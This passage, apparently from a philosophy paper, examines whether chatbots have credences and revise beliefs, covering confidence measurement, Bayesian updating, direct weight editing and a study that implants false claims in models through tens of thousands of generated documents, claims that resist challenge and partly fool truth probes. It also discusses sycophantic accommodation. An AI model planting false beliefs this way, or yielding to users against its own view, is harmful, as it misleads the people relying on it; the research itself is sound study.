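Chalmers argues that a project to log a chatbot's attitudes needs only generalized attitudes, the kind that even a thermostat has. This is his reply to an objection many people will raise, that a chatbot has no mind and therefore no attitudes to log. He distinguishes this project from what he calls mentalistic interpretability, which would use the same methods to find out whether AI systems have genuine beliefs and desires.

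With attitudes of that kind, the presupposition argument succeeds, but we learn little about minds from it, and a sceptic can fairly complain that this changes the subject. Someone who wonders whether a chatbot took her word for something may want to know whether she convinced anybody, and a generalized attitude leaves that open. Chalmers would answer that there are several notions similar to belief, and that arguments over which of them is *really* belief are at least partly verbal. That answer will not satisfy anyone who thinks that belief requires consciousness, because they will think a substantive question remains.

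The sceptic's complaint matters less for the five conditions of deference, though, because none of them refers to a mind. A thermostat's generalized attitudes fall short of deference because nobody can tell a thermostat anything, not because it is mindless. So generalized attitudes of the right kind can be enough for deference in this functional sense.

It remains to be established whether the chatbot's state is of the right kind. Generalized attitudes include suppositions and goals as well as beliefs, and a chatbot that merely supposes that Sydney is the capital has not changed its view in any sense. Dropping the requirement of a mind does not distinguish these states, but an experiment might, if researchers could find the state that carries "Sydney is the capital" after the user's remark and suppress it. If the chatbot then went back to using Canberra for the quiz, the embassies and the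 letter to parliament, the state had functioned as a belief in that conversation. If only the quiz answer changed, the state was closer to a premise accepted for the quiz.

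## Degrees of belief and how to measure them

The numerical accounts of deference require a system to have degrees of belief, or credences, and not just states that work as beliefs. They describe a system whose credence moves from 0.3 to 0.63, or one that adopts an expert's credence as its own. A chatbot produces many probabilities, including one for every token in its vocabulary, but none of these is automatically a credence.

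### What makes a number a credence

Measuring credence by bets works best for people who are neutral about risk. Someone with a credence of 0.75 who hates losing money might offer only 60 cents, not 75, for a ticket that pays a dollar if she is right. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that every model tested on decisions about accepting contracts was risk-averse, so a model's betting prices may also understate its credences.

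Betting also gives a reason why credences should obey the laws of probability. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, describe an agent with a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in B, when exactly one of the two must happen. The agent would pay $1.10 in total for a ticket on each and get back exactly $1. A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is called a Dutch book, and one exists against any agent whose credences violate the axioms of probability.

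People violate the axioms too. When they separately judge three or more mutually exclusive possibilities, their probabilities tend to add up to more than 1. We still credit people with degrees of belief, so a few violations should not disqualify a model either. But if a model's numbers were scattered enough, we would have no reason to treat them as measurements of one underlying credence.

As with the umbrella, credences also play a role in choice. Suppose a doctor thinks that missing a case of kidney disease is twice as bad as ordering an unnecessary test. If p is her credence that the patient has the disease, she should order the test when

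p × 2 > (1 − p) × 1

which means when p is above one third. If her credence rises from 0.2 to 0.5, her decision should change, even if she never puts a number on it.

Philosophers disagree about whether a credence is anything more than this role. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) distinguish two views. Mentalists hold that credences are real mental states that, together with preferences, cause behaviour, while behaviourists hold that they are only part of a formal description of an agent's choices. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, exactly one set of credences lets us describe the agent as maximising expected utility.

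Keeling and Street think that researchers who attribute confidence to language models generally mean it literally, as a mental state, since many of them want models to be honest about their internal states. But *BASIL* (2025), a study of sycophancy, uses "beliefs" for the probabilities that a model states, and explicitly does not assume that these correspond to anything inside the model.

### Asking for a number and counting answers

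The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model. If a user asks a chatbot how confident it is that Canberra is the capital of Australia and it writes "75%", one might infer a credence of 0.75. Some researchers have the model choose a verbal label instead of giving a number. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a prompt that shows a model its own earlier answer and has it choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1).

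Keeling and Street object that a model's choice of words is partly random, so the same question might have produced "60%" or "90%". Even if the model has a credence, whether it reports the right one is a matter of chance. This is a good reason not to rely on a single report, but noisy reports can still be informative, and people's reports of their confidence vary too. A more serious worry is that models learn from human writing how confident people sound on various subjects. A model might therefore write "75%" because a person would, whatever its own state.

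Another measure is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If a model answers "Canberra" 95 times out of 100, one infers a credence of about 0.95. But the count depends on settings that the user controls. One of these is temperature, T, which determines how strongly the program favours likely tokens. The network gives each token k a score x_k, and the token's probability is

P(k) = e^(x_k/T) / (the sum of e^(x/T) over all tokens)

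Suppose a model at a temperature of 1 gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.3. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Canberra" rises to about 0.84, and at 2 it falls to about 0.60. Another common setting excludes unlikely tokens, which could make "Canberra" the answer in 100 out of 100 samples. These settings don't change the model's weights, so they should not change what the model believes.

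Keeling and Street accept that there may be a natural choice of settings, the temperature used in training (usually 1) with no tokens excluded. They object that nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer at those settings should match a credence. One reason to doubt that it would is that a person with a credence of 0.7 that Canberra is the capital, asked 100 times for her best answer, would say "Canberra" every time. A model that said it 70 times would be more like the people in the experiment with the flashing lights, who predicted green on three-quarters of the trials.

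### From the probability of a token to a credence

The remaining measure is to read the network's output probabilities directly, which avoids the random choice of words. But as with the letter "B" earlier, it is difficult to get from the probability of a token to a credence in a proposition. Millière and Buckner call this the bridging problem.

Suppose a user asks "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and the network gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55, "yes" 0.20, "No" 0.15 and all other tokens 0.10. One could read the model's credence in three ways:

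- It is 0.55, the probability of "Yes". But "yes" means the same thing, so there is no good reason to leave it out.
- It is 0.75, the sum for "Yes" and "yes". But by the same method the credence that Canberra is *not* the capital would be 0.15, and the two should add up to 1.
- It is 0.75/(0.75 + 0.15), or about 0.83, which ignores everything except "yes" and "no" answers. But the other tokens may include "probably" and "unsure", which also express views on the question.

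Keeling and Street doubt that a more complicated rule would help. If a model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.70 and "probably" 0.12, the rule would have to combine each word's probability with the confidence that word expresses, and there is no obvious way to do so.

Rewording the question can add further variation to the readings, even though the proposition is the same. If the user asked "Is it true that Canberra is the capital of Australia?", the network might assign a probability of 0.40 to "Yes", 0.25 to "yes", 0.20 to "No" and 0.15 to everything else. The three readings would then be 0.40, 0.65 and 0.76.

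These differences matter for deference. Suppose that a source who is right 80 per cent of the time says that Canberra is not the capital. A system that started with a credence of 0.55 that it is should drop to about 0.23 and change its answer. A system that started at 0.83 should end up just above 0.5 and keep its answer. So if a chatbot switches, whether it weighed the source's word sensibly or gave way too easily can depend on which reading of its initial credence is right.

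Longer answers add another complication, because the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If a reply starts with "The" with probability 0.4 and then continues "capital is Canberra" with probability 0.9, the whole reply has probability 0.36. The one-word reply "Canberra" might have probability 0.5. Both replies name the same city, so the difference reflects phrasing rather than confidence about which city is the capital. One could add the two probabilities, but that would still leave out the countless other ways of saying that the capital is Canberra.

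### Whether there is anything to measure

All three measures could be unreliable even if models have credences. Keeling and Street treat the existence of credences as a separate question from whether the measures are reliable. They consider it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive.

The argument they find most promising is that credences would explain some of what models can do. A model that has moved through a simulated environment using text commands can describe its layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about where things are. But it might instead be relying on patterns in how people write about space. Truth probes provide some evidence too, though a probe could also succeed by reading desires that happened to match the truth. Even a state that represents something as true might not come in degrees. When a probe gives a statement a probability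 of 0.88, that figure is the probe's confidence in its classification, which may differ from the model's confidence in the statement.

The two kinds of scepticism are harder to separate for behaviourists. On their view, a model has a set of credences if that set fits its choices well. If no set fits, the model has no credences for a better instrument to find. Mentalists can treat the same choices as evidence without treating them as decisive. When Keeling and Street wrote, researchers relied mainly on reports, repetition and output probabilities, but several groups have since studied choices as well.

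### Calibration

A model is calibrated if 80 per cent of the propositions to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent are true, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration makes a model's reports more useful, but it is weak evidence that the model has credences. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated without ever looking at the sky. A model could also become calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. An overconfident person, meanwhile, has credences even though they are badly calibrated. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that the confidence models report is more closely related to their commitment to an answer than to whether the answer is right.

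Calibration also averages over many questions, so it can hide contradictions about a single one. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) looked for such contradictions in Jev, a commercial system from TypeSafe that answers with probabilities instead of text, and in Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, which they ran without written reasoning.

### A statement and its negation

Li, He and Li used 160 items, each with three possible labels, of which exactly one applies. In most of them, the label describes whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For every label, they asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?" The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1. They measured Qwen's confidence both from its output probabilities and by asking it for a number. The results for the 480 pairs were:

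| | Jev | Qwen, output probabilities | Qwen, stated numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs with "no" to both questions | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both questions | 31 | 4 | 47 |

When one sentence was labelled as following from the other, Qwen's output probabilities averaged 0.11 for the statement and only 0.42 for its negation. The numbers it stated, however, erred in the opposite direction overall. Both measures came from the same weights, so at least one of them misrepresents whatever credences Qwen has. This supports Keeling and Street's doubts about measurement, but it doesn't show that Qwen has no credences.

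Li and colleagues also measured the effect of rewording. With three labels, "not X" means the same as "either Y or Z", but Jev's probabilities for the two wordings differed by 0.06 on average, and Qwen's output probabilities differed by 0.11. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1, and a similar excess has been found in people.

Filbry and colleagues asked three models about future events, such as whether a new Spider-Man film would score 95 per cent or higher on a review site. They tested whether each model gave the same probability to two descriptions of one event, whether its probabilities for a full set of alternatives added up to 1, and whether it ever rated a narrower event more likely than a broader one that included it. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, the models' answers allowed a Dutch book more than half the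 time for almost every combination of model and test. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a lasting representation shared across conversations. The better scores within a conversation are not strong evidence of credences, because a model that has written "0.7" can work out that the alternative should get 0.3 even if it had no view beforehand. The failures between conversations are more informative. They are evidence against the weights storing one precise credence for each event, though a model may still form a credence during a conversation.

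More capable models may follow the rules of logic and probability more closely. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models violate these rules less often than smaller ones.

### Whether stated confidence predicts choices

A credence should guide what a system does, so a better test is to compare a model's stated probabilities with its decisions. In the contracts experiment, models' decisions were roughly rational given the chances of success they had stated.

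In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran stricter tests on four medical tasks, with 200 patients in each. They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In one conversation, a model stated the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide. Because the conversations were separate, the model could not fit its decision to a number it had already written.

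One test was whether the stated probability reflected all the information the model used in its decisions. If the model gives a group of patients the same probability of 0.3, but those it diagnoses with the condition turn out to be ill more often than those it doesn't, its decisions reflect information that the stated probability left out. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though often by a small margin. Using the decision along with the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of about 5 or 6 per cent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout.

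The other test checked whether decisions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one. Neither test assumes anything about what the model wants, so beliefs and desires do not have to be worked out together.

The failures on the first test are evidence that the models' reports are unreliable, not that the models lack credences. If anything, a model whose decisions contain more information than its stated probabilities may have a credence that it reports badly. Passing both tests would not have proved that a model had credences either. As Yamin and colleagues point out, it would show only that the model behaved like some roughly rational agent with those credences, and a skilled deceiver could pass.

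Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, come closer to testing whether models have credences, because they do not treat any single answer as the credence. They used 500 cases from each of three tasks, which were testing patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. For each case, they gave nine models 16 separate prompts, asking how likely something was in three and for a decision in the other 13. Some of the decisions were equivalent. For example, deciding whether to act when the threshold is a probability of one third is equivalent to deciding whether to act when a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or whether to accept a bet that wins two points or loses one.

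They then supposed that a single hidden number, z, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For yes-or-no decisions, they used the formula

log-odds of "yes" = a + b × (log-odds of z)

where a and b are constants for each prompt, and b is positive, so that a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve them.

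A sceptic could reply that z need not be a credence. In the medical cases, it might measure how alarming a patient's record looks, and alarm would also make a model more inclined to order tests. But a vague sense of alarm would not explain why GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models tested, changed its decisions at close to the probabilities that the instructions implied, whether the prompt mentioned a threshold, costs or a bet. Weaker models often needed a higher z to act when the prompt described the decision as a bet.

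For behaviourists, this is good evidence that the strongest models have credences, at least about yes-or-no questions of this sort. Mentalists can still ask whether any inner state corresponds to z. The result also weakens the objection to asking models for a number, because for the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined.

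Smolin and Wilder also examined whether these credences depend on the model alone or also on the conversation. They had two models write several different pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. A credence may therefore depend on the context as well as the weights, so a user's remark could change it.

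Researchers could use this method on the chatbot that switched to B. They would copy the conversation many times after the user's remark, then ask some copies for the probability that Sydney is the capital, offer others bets on it, and have others book a hotel near the embassies. If a credence of about 0.65 predicted the answers, bets and bookings, the remark would have changed the chatbot's credence in the behaviourist sense. If the chatbot said "65%" but bet and booked as though the probability were 0.1, the remark would have changed only its report.

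## Revising a belief in response to evidence

A system can defer on a question it has already settled only if it can change its view. Chatbots' answers do change, but this alone does not show that they revise beliefs in response to evidence, since a person's answers may also change after a blow to the head.

### Helton's argument

Someone who believes that there is coffee in the pot will normally stop believing it when she sees that the pot is empty. Helton (2020), in *If You Can’t Change What You Believe, You Don’t Believe It*, argues that the ability to respond to evidence in this way is part of what makes a state a belief:

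1. Anyone who believes p, and has strong evidence against p that nothing else undermines, ought rationally to revise the belief.
2. Anyone who ought rationally to revise a state is able to do so, using psychological mechanisms and skills that she already has.
3. So anyone who believes p is able to revise the belief when she has evidence of that kind.

Revising a belief can mean holding it less firmly, suspending judgement or dropping it. The conclusion is that people can revise their beliefs, not that they usually do, so stubborn people still have beliefs. Revision doesn't have to be voluntary either, just as people can fall asleep or recognise a friend's voice but can't do either at will.

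A thinker is rationally required to revise a belief in response to evidence only if she already has the skills to do so, and this restriction matters for machines. Someone who reads no Mandarin is not required to correct a belief because of a Mandarin text in front of her, even though she could take lessons. But feelings and other beliefs do not excuse a failure to revise. If she is too fond of a friend to accept evidence that the friend stole from her, she still ought to accept it, because she has the skills she needs and would change her mind if the affection faded.

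Helton considers a hard case in which Sheryl knows that the farmers' market is on Fridays, and then a small brain lesion leaves her unable to revise this one view. The market moves to Sundays. Her friends tell her so, and she even comes across it on a Sunday, but she still turns up every Friday. Helton denies that Sheryl believes the market is on Fridays, though it seems natural to say that she does, and replies that sincerely asserting something, acting on it and reasoning from it are not enough for belief. Helton's example is Carolyn, a teenager in a novel who speaks, acts and reasons as though her uncle were a vampire. She believes all along that he molests her, and the fantasy helps her cope.

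Carolyn is a good example of someone who does all three things without believing. But she has a true belief underneath the fantasy, while Sheryl has no competing belief about the market. Many people will therefore still think that Sheryl believes what she says, so Helton's case depends mainly on the two premises.

### What a model with frozen weights can revise

Suppose Australia moved its capital to Sydney tomorrow. A chatbot that finished training last month would still have Canberra stored in its weights as the capital, and news reports that users pasted into conversations would not change those weights. Its developers could retrain it, but that is more like teaching someone Mandarin than giving them evidence. If beliefs must be able to change in response to evidence, and retraining does not count as such a change, then what the weights store about Canberra is not a belief.

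Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models also learn from their context. If a user gives a model the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi and then asks about Marie Curie, the model will often answer better than if asked about Curie straight away. Similarly, a chatbot that reads a report of the move can answer "Sydney" for the rest of the conversation. It loses the correction when the conversation ends, but people also forget things they have learned.

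This reply may leave models without dispositional (stored) beliefs. Only the model's activations change during a conversation, and on Chalmers's division these encode occurrent (active) attitudes. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that models might therefore have only occurrent beliefs. The weights would hold fixed representations that guide what the model writes but that no rational obligation applies to. Helton means the argument to cover stored beliefs as well as active ones, so it does not exempt the weights. A chatbot would believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia only while answering a question about it.

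The case of a person with severe amnesia makes this result look less compelling. Suppose she forgets anything new within minutes. She can accept that the market has moved to Sundays, but an hour later she will say Fridays again. It would be strange to conclude that she has no lasting beliefs about what she learned before her illness. So either a revision that lasts a few minutes meets Helton's condition, in which case the chatbot's stored states may meet it too, or the condition is too strict.

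Dispositionalists have another reply, since a chatbot's dispositions depend on its context as well as its weights. Once the chatbot has read the report, it is no longer disposed to name Canberra, so its dispositional belief has changed for the rest of the conversation. Representationalists who identify the belief with something stored in the weights cannot give this reply, because reading the report does not change the weights.

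Helton's distinction between skills and mental states also applies to chatbots that keep their answers when corrected. If a chatbot keeps answering "Canberra" only because its developer instructed it to, it resembles the loyal friend, since it would change its answer if someone removed the instruction. A chatbot that could not use the report under any instructions would be more like Sheryl.

### Norms that may not apply to machines

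Helton's first premise assumes that believers have rational obligations. Someone who thinks machines have no obligations can use the premise to argue that machines have no beliefs, however readily they change their answers.

The philosopher Camila Hernandez Flowerman develops a wider argument of this sort, starting from three views of the norms of belief. Some philosophers deny that there are any. Others, whom she calls mere constitutivists, accept a norm only in a trivial or conceptual sense. The chess rule that a bishop moves diagonally is similar, since it is part of what it is to be a bishop but does not tell people what they ought to do. Normativists hold that the norm has real force, so that a person who believes something false or unfounded has gone wrong in a way that matters. Hernandez Flowerman argues that if either mere constitutivism or normativism is correct, language models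 cannot have beliefs or intentions because of the way they are built, and that only the view that belief has no norms leaves open the possibility that they can.

How convincing this is depends on what it takes to be subject to a norm. Coelho Mollo and Millière think later training can ensure that a model's states have the function of tracking the truth. If that is enough, some of those states may satisfy a mere constitutivist. If being subject to a norm means being answerable for what one thinks, as Brandom held, training will not make a model subject to one.

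Helton's own account of rational obligation falls between these. On this account, norms of rationality need not guide anyone's thinking, since a norm is "a measuring tape, not a whip". One can measure a chatbot's answers against the evidence as easily as a person's. But Helton also ties blame to character. A person who feels no remorse after hurting a friend can be blamed even if she can't control her feelings, because the lack of remorse shows how little she cares. Ignoring evidence likewise shows how little someone cares about the truth. If a chatbot cares about nothing, it can fall short of the standard without being to blame, and a normativist may say that it never had the obligation.

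Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that disputes over whether machines take part in language conflate separate dimensions of meaning and agency. The same criticism applies to the dispute over machine belief. A system's states may respond to evidence as a norm requires even if nobody can hold the system responsible for them. Experiments can test whether the states respond this way, but not whether the system is responsible for them.

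### Changing the context, the training or the weights

There are three ways to bring a chatbot up to date about Australia's new capital:

- A user can put a news report into its context. The weights stay the same, and the change lasts as long as the report remains in the context.
- The developers can train it further on reports of the move. This changes the weights, so the new answer carries over to every later conversation.
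- The developers can edit the weights directly. They calculate a change to a small part of the network that makes the model continue "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". This change lasts too, although the model has not read anything about the move.

The best-known direct edit to a language model made it complete sentences as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues described the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for where a model recalls facts about a subject. They scrambled the model's input for the subject's name until it could no longer complete a sentence correctly, then restored its internal states one by one to see which brought the right answer back. Restoring states in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, had a large effect.

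They then treated a table of weights in one of those layers, W, as a kind of directory. The list of numbers k that stands for "Eiffel Tower" goes in, and the product Wk, which carries information about the tower, comes out. The editor finds an output v* that would make the model write "Rome", and changes the weights so that k leads to it. In a simplified form, the new weights are

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

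Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*. For any input at right angles to k, the output stays the same. The full method also changes the layer's outputs for other common inputs as little as possible.

The edited model also placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome when the prompt used different words, and its longer passages about the tower fitted the new location. But the new association went only from the tower to Rome, so the edit did not ensure that the model would list the tower when someone asked about the sights of Rome.

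In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues found that editing a fact in a model often failed to change other facts that should change with it. Stating the new fact in the model's context worked better. The same year, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues showed that edits can also affect what a model says about unrelated facts. After an edit that placed the Louvre in Rome, a passing mention of the Louvre could lead a model to write that Barack Obama was from Rome.

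The formula helps to explain both kinds of failure. The edit takes effect whenever the numbers for the edited name appear, even if the fact is irrelevant, and has little effect on a consequence that comes up without the name. A person who became convinced that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would have to reconsider many other things, such as what stands on the Champ de Mars in Paris, but would not start to doubt where Obama was born.

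### Facts implanted by training

Training on documents produces something more like a belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared all three ways of changing a model, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false claims of varying plausibility. One of the more believable claims was that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. An egregious one was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

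The training method used about 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, which a language model wrote as if the claim were true. Slocum and colleagues mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages, because a model trained on the documents alone tended to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions. They compared this method with placing the most persuasive instructions they could write in the model's context, and with a more recent method of direct editing.

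The researchers tested how far a claim spread by setting tasks that depended on it indirectly. For the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Both training and instructions led the model to use most of the false claims in such tasks, while direct editing did poorly throughout. A model trained on the false law of gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

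When challenged, the trained model mostly kept the false claim, while the model that had only received instructions often gave it up. In one test, the experimenters told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns and pointed out contradictions. The trained model sometimes tried to persuade its opponent with details from the documents. More time to think also made little difference. Qwen3-32B, which reasons in writing before it answers, sometimes mentioned that 350°F is the common advice and still settled on 450°F.

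The egregious claims were less stable. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Like a person with fragmented beliefs, it gave different answers depending on how the subject came up.

Slocum and colleagues count survival under challenge as a sign of belief. On Helton's view, an attitude that no evidence could change would not be a belief. The two views are compatible if a model keeps a claim when the evidence against it is weak and abandons it when the evidence is strong. Keeping the claim in the debates may even have been reasonable, since the model had been trained on tens of thousands of documents that supported it and its opponent offered only arguments. To show that the model had a belief in Helton's sense and not an idée fixe like Sheryl's, one would have to strengthen the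 counter-evidence step by step and find the point at which the model abandoned the claim.

Slocum and colleagues also used ordinary truth probes to look inside the models. The probes classified most of the claims implanted by training as true, and the facts they replaced as false. They did the same for claims that the model had only been given in instructions, although the model abandoned those claims under pressure. A probe's classification is therefore a poor guide to how firmly a model holds a claim.

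They then tried a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims, and trained probes to tell false claims from true ones on subjects the probes had not seen. The probes detected most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones. Detecting a false claim does not show that the model disbelieved it. One probe relied partly on how normal a statement seemed, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

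### Whether updates follow Bayes' rule

A change of view can be too large or too small for the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the right size. For two rival hypotheses it says

new odds = old odds × (how likely the evidence is on one hypothesis / how likely it is on the other)

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tests this on base models. In one example, a text about literature ends "My favourite author is", and the experimenters compare the probabilities the model assigns to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare". They then insert the remark "I prefer reading social observers" and compare the probabilities again. In a separate run, they measure the probability the model assigns to that remark after each author's name. From the model's own probabilities for the remark, they calculate the change that Bayes' rule requires and compare it with the actual change.

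Over 6,460 such cases, the correlation between required and actual changes ranged from about 0.48 for a very small version of GPT-2 to 0.74 for models with 8 and 15 billion weights. Larger models generally did better, but all the models changed their odds too little. Even the best made, on average, less than half the required change on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 2 on Austen against Shakespeare, and assigns the remark eight times as high a probability from an Austen reader as from a Shakespeare reader. The odds should become 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. A model that made 0.46 times the required change on the logarithmic scale would end up at about 1.3 to 1, or 0.57.

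Some of this shortfall may come from the measurement, which treats the probability of a string of words as a credence. The shortfall was larger when the inserted remark was an improbable string. The sentence is also about whoever is writing it, so a model could pass the test by consistently predicting what a writer will say next, without having a view of its own.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a model updates a state and then acts on it. In each of five rounds, a user chooses among three flights and the model has to recommend one. The model must work out from the user's earlier choices how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. The best strategy is to start with a probability for every set of preferences, update the probabilities by Bayes'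 rule after each choice, and recommend the flight with the highest expected value.

Without special training, Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, agreed with the ideal strategy at close to the chance rate of one third. A version trained on the flights that users actually chose agreed 69 per cent of the time, and a version trained on the ideal strategy's recommendations, which are sometimes wrong, agreed 84 per cent of the time. Training on users' actual choices probably worked less well because, after only a round or two, the next choice depends on preferences that the user has not yet revealed. Those choices then teach the model to expect things it could not have known, whereas the recommendations teach it what the evidence supports.

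Both trained versions gave similar results when the evidence came in a different order, as Bayes' rule requires. When the version trained on ideal recommendations made a mistake, it gave an average probability of 52 per cent to the ideal strategy's second choice and 17 per cent to that strategy's last choice. Probes could read the user's likely preferences from the middle layers of both versions, but more accurately in this version than in the one trained on true answers. Altering the internal state that the probes read changed the recommendations, though no single layer or token accounted for the whole effect. When Tsvilodub and colleagues transplanted this state from the version trained on ideal recommendations into the one trained on true answers, the latter's recommendations improved, but remained worse than the former's. The version trained on true answers seemed to hold information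 about the user that it did not fully use.

This is fairly strong evidence that a language model *can* revise a belief-like state in proportion to evidence and act on the result. But it concerns one narrow task and a model trained for it, so it does not show that chatbots usually do this. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* reports that some ways of getting a model to update produce nearly Bayesian results, while others rely on learned rules of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task. That can happen if the model starts with wrong assumptions about the world, since even perfect updating from them gives bad answers.

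*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes a proof that an ideal predictor trained on a certain mixture of artificial processes will in effect perform Bayesian inference on its context. According to the paper, the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language, and such results do not imply that training updates a model's weights by Bayes' rule.

### Revising for a reason

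Even a change of exactly the right size might not be reasoning. In *What Is Inference?* (2014), the philosopher Paul Boghossian describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks he is having fun, goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, but he does not infer the second from the first. Boghossian therefore proposes that a person infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to support it and draws it for that reason. On this condition, a chatbot that read the news report and switched to Sydney would have reasoned only if it took the report to show that the capital had moved.

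Many philosophers find this too demanding. Young children and some animals seem to draw conclusions, but it is doubtful that they think about what supports what. Adults often cannot say what their evidence was. In Susanna Siegel's example, you queue at the post office, listen to the clerk dealing with a customer, and it strikes you that the clerk is kind. You probably inferred this from what you heard, although you could not identify what gave you the impression.

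There is also a threat of regress, which Lewis Carroll made famous in 1895. Suppose that taking the premises to support the conclusion is itself a belief. To infer the conclusion from the premises and this belief, the thinker would need another belief, that together they support the conclusion, and so on without end. Boghossian answers that taking the premises to support the conclusion is a matter of following a rule and need not be a belief. But it is hard to explain how someone follows a rule without inferring what it requires in a particular case.

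A strict version of the condition would be hard to apply to chatbots. A model that reasons in writing may produce a sentence such as "The report is recent, so the capital has changed", which looks like taking one thing to support another. But written reasoning is often a poor guide to what produced an answer, and a model that answers without writing out any reasoning may still have responded to the evidence.

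A weaker standard requires that the change depend on the support the evidence gives. Stronger evidence should then produce a larger change, and irrelevant text containing the same words should produce little or none. The change should also reverse if the support disappears. Suppose the user adds that the report about Sydney was a prop from a film. If the chatbot had switched because the report was evidence, it should go back to Canberra. The remark should not have this effect if the chatbot had switched because the word "Sydney" kept appearing, since the word is no less frequent than before.

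Direct editing fails this standard because, much like a blow on the head, it changes the model without giving it evidence. An edit that changes where the model places the Eiffel Tower uses nothing that supports the new location, and the same calculation could have put the tower on the moon.

Training on documents is harder to classify. The documents do contain support for the claim, but the procedure changes the weights to make the text more probable, whether or not it is good evidence. Still, what a model already knows affects the outcome. The same method implanted a claim about a golfer's decision firmly but a false law of gravity only loosely, as one would expect of someone who had much better reasons to trust the usual law. Slocum and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models trained on conflicting claims tended to favour those from sources that looked trustworthy. If a model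 had first learned that a publisher prints only fiction, and training on that publisher's reports then left its answer about the capital unchanged, it would be hard to deny that the model was responding to reasons even during training.

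## What happens when a model adopts a claim made by someone else

A news report can give a chatbot detailed evidence that a capital has moved. "I think it is B" tells it only that somebody holds an opinion. If the chatbot answers "A" before this remark and "B" after it, there are three possible explanations:

- Revision: the chatbot took the user's opinion as evidence and changed its view of which city is the capital.
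- Accommodation: the chatbot kept its view and wrote "B" to satisfy the user.
- Copying: the chatbot wrote "B" because its context put "B" forward as an answer, and it would have done so whoever had put it there.

Only revision is epistemic deference. The explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes the circumstances:

| Change | Revision | Accommodation | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
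| The source is more reliable | Larger shift | Little difference | Same shift |
| Someone other than the user makes the claim | Depends on how reliable they are | Little or no shift | Same shift |
| The user will never see the answer | Same shift | Smaller shift | Same shift |
| A later task depends on the answer | New answer guides the task | Old view guides the task | No clear prediction |

These predictions apply to pure cases, but a model could revise its view on one question and accommodate the user on the next, or do both to some degree at once.

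### How far a model's expressed support follows the user's

The study behind the *Pander Score* measures how large the shift is, whatever the explanation. Each prompt is a message from an imaginary user who leans towards or against some proposition, or is neutral. For each proposition, the researchers fitted a line:

log-odds of the model's expressed credence = a + b × (log-odds of the user's apparent credence)

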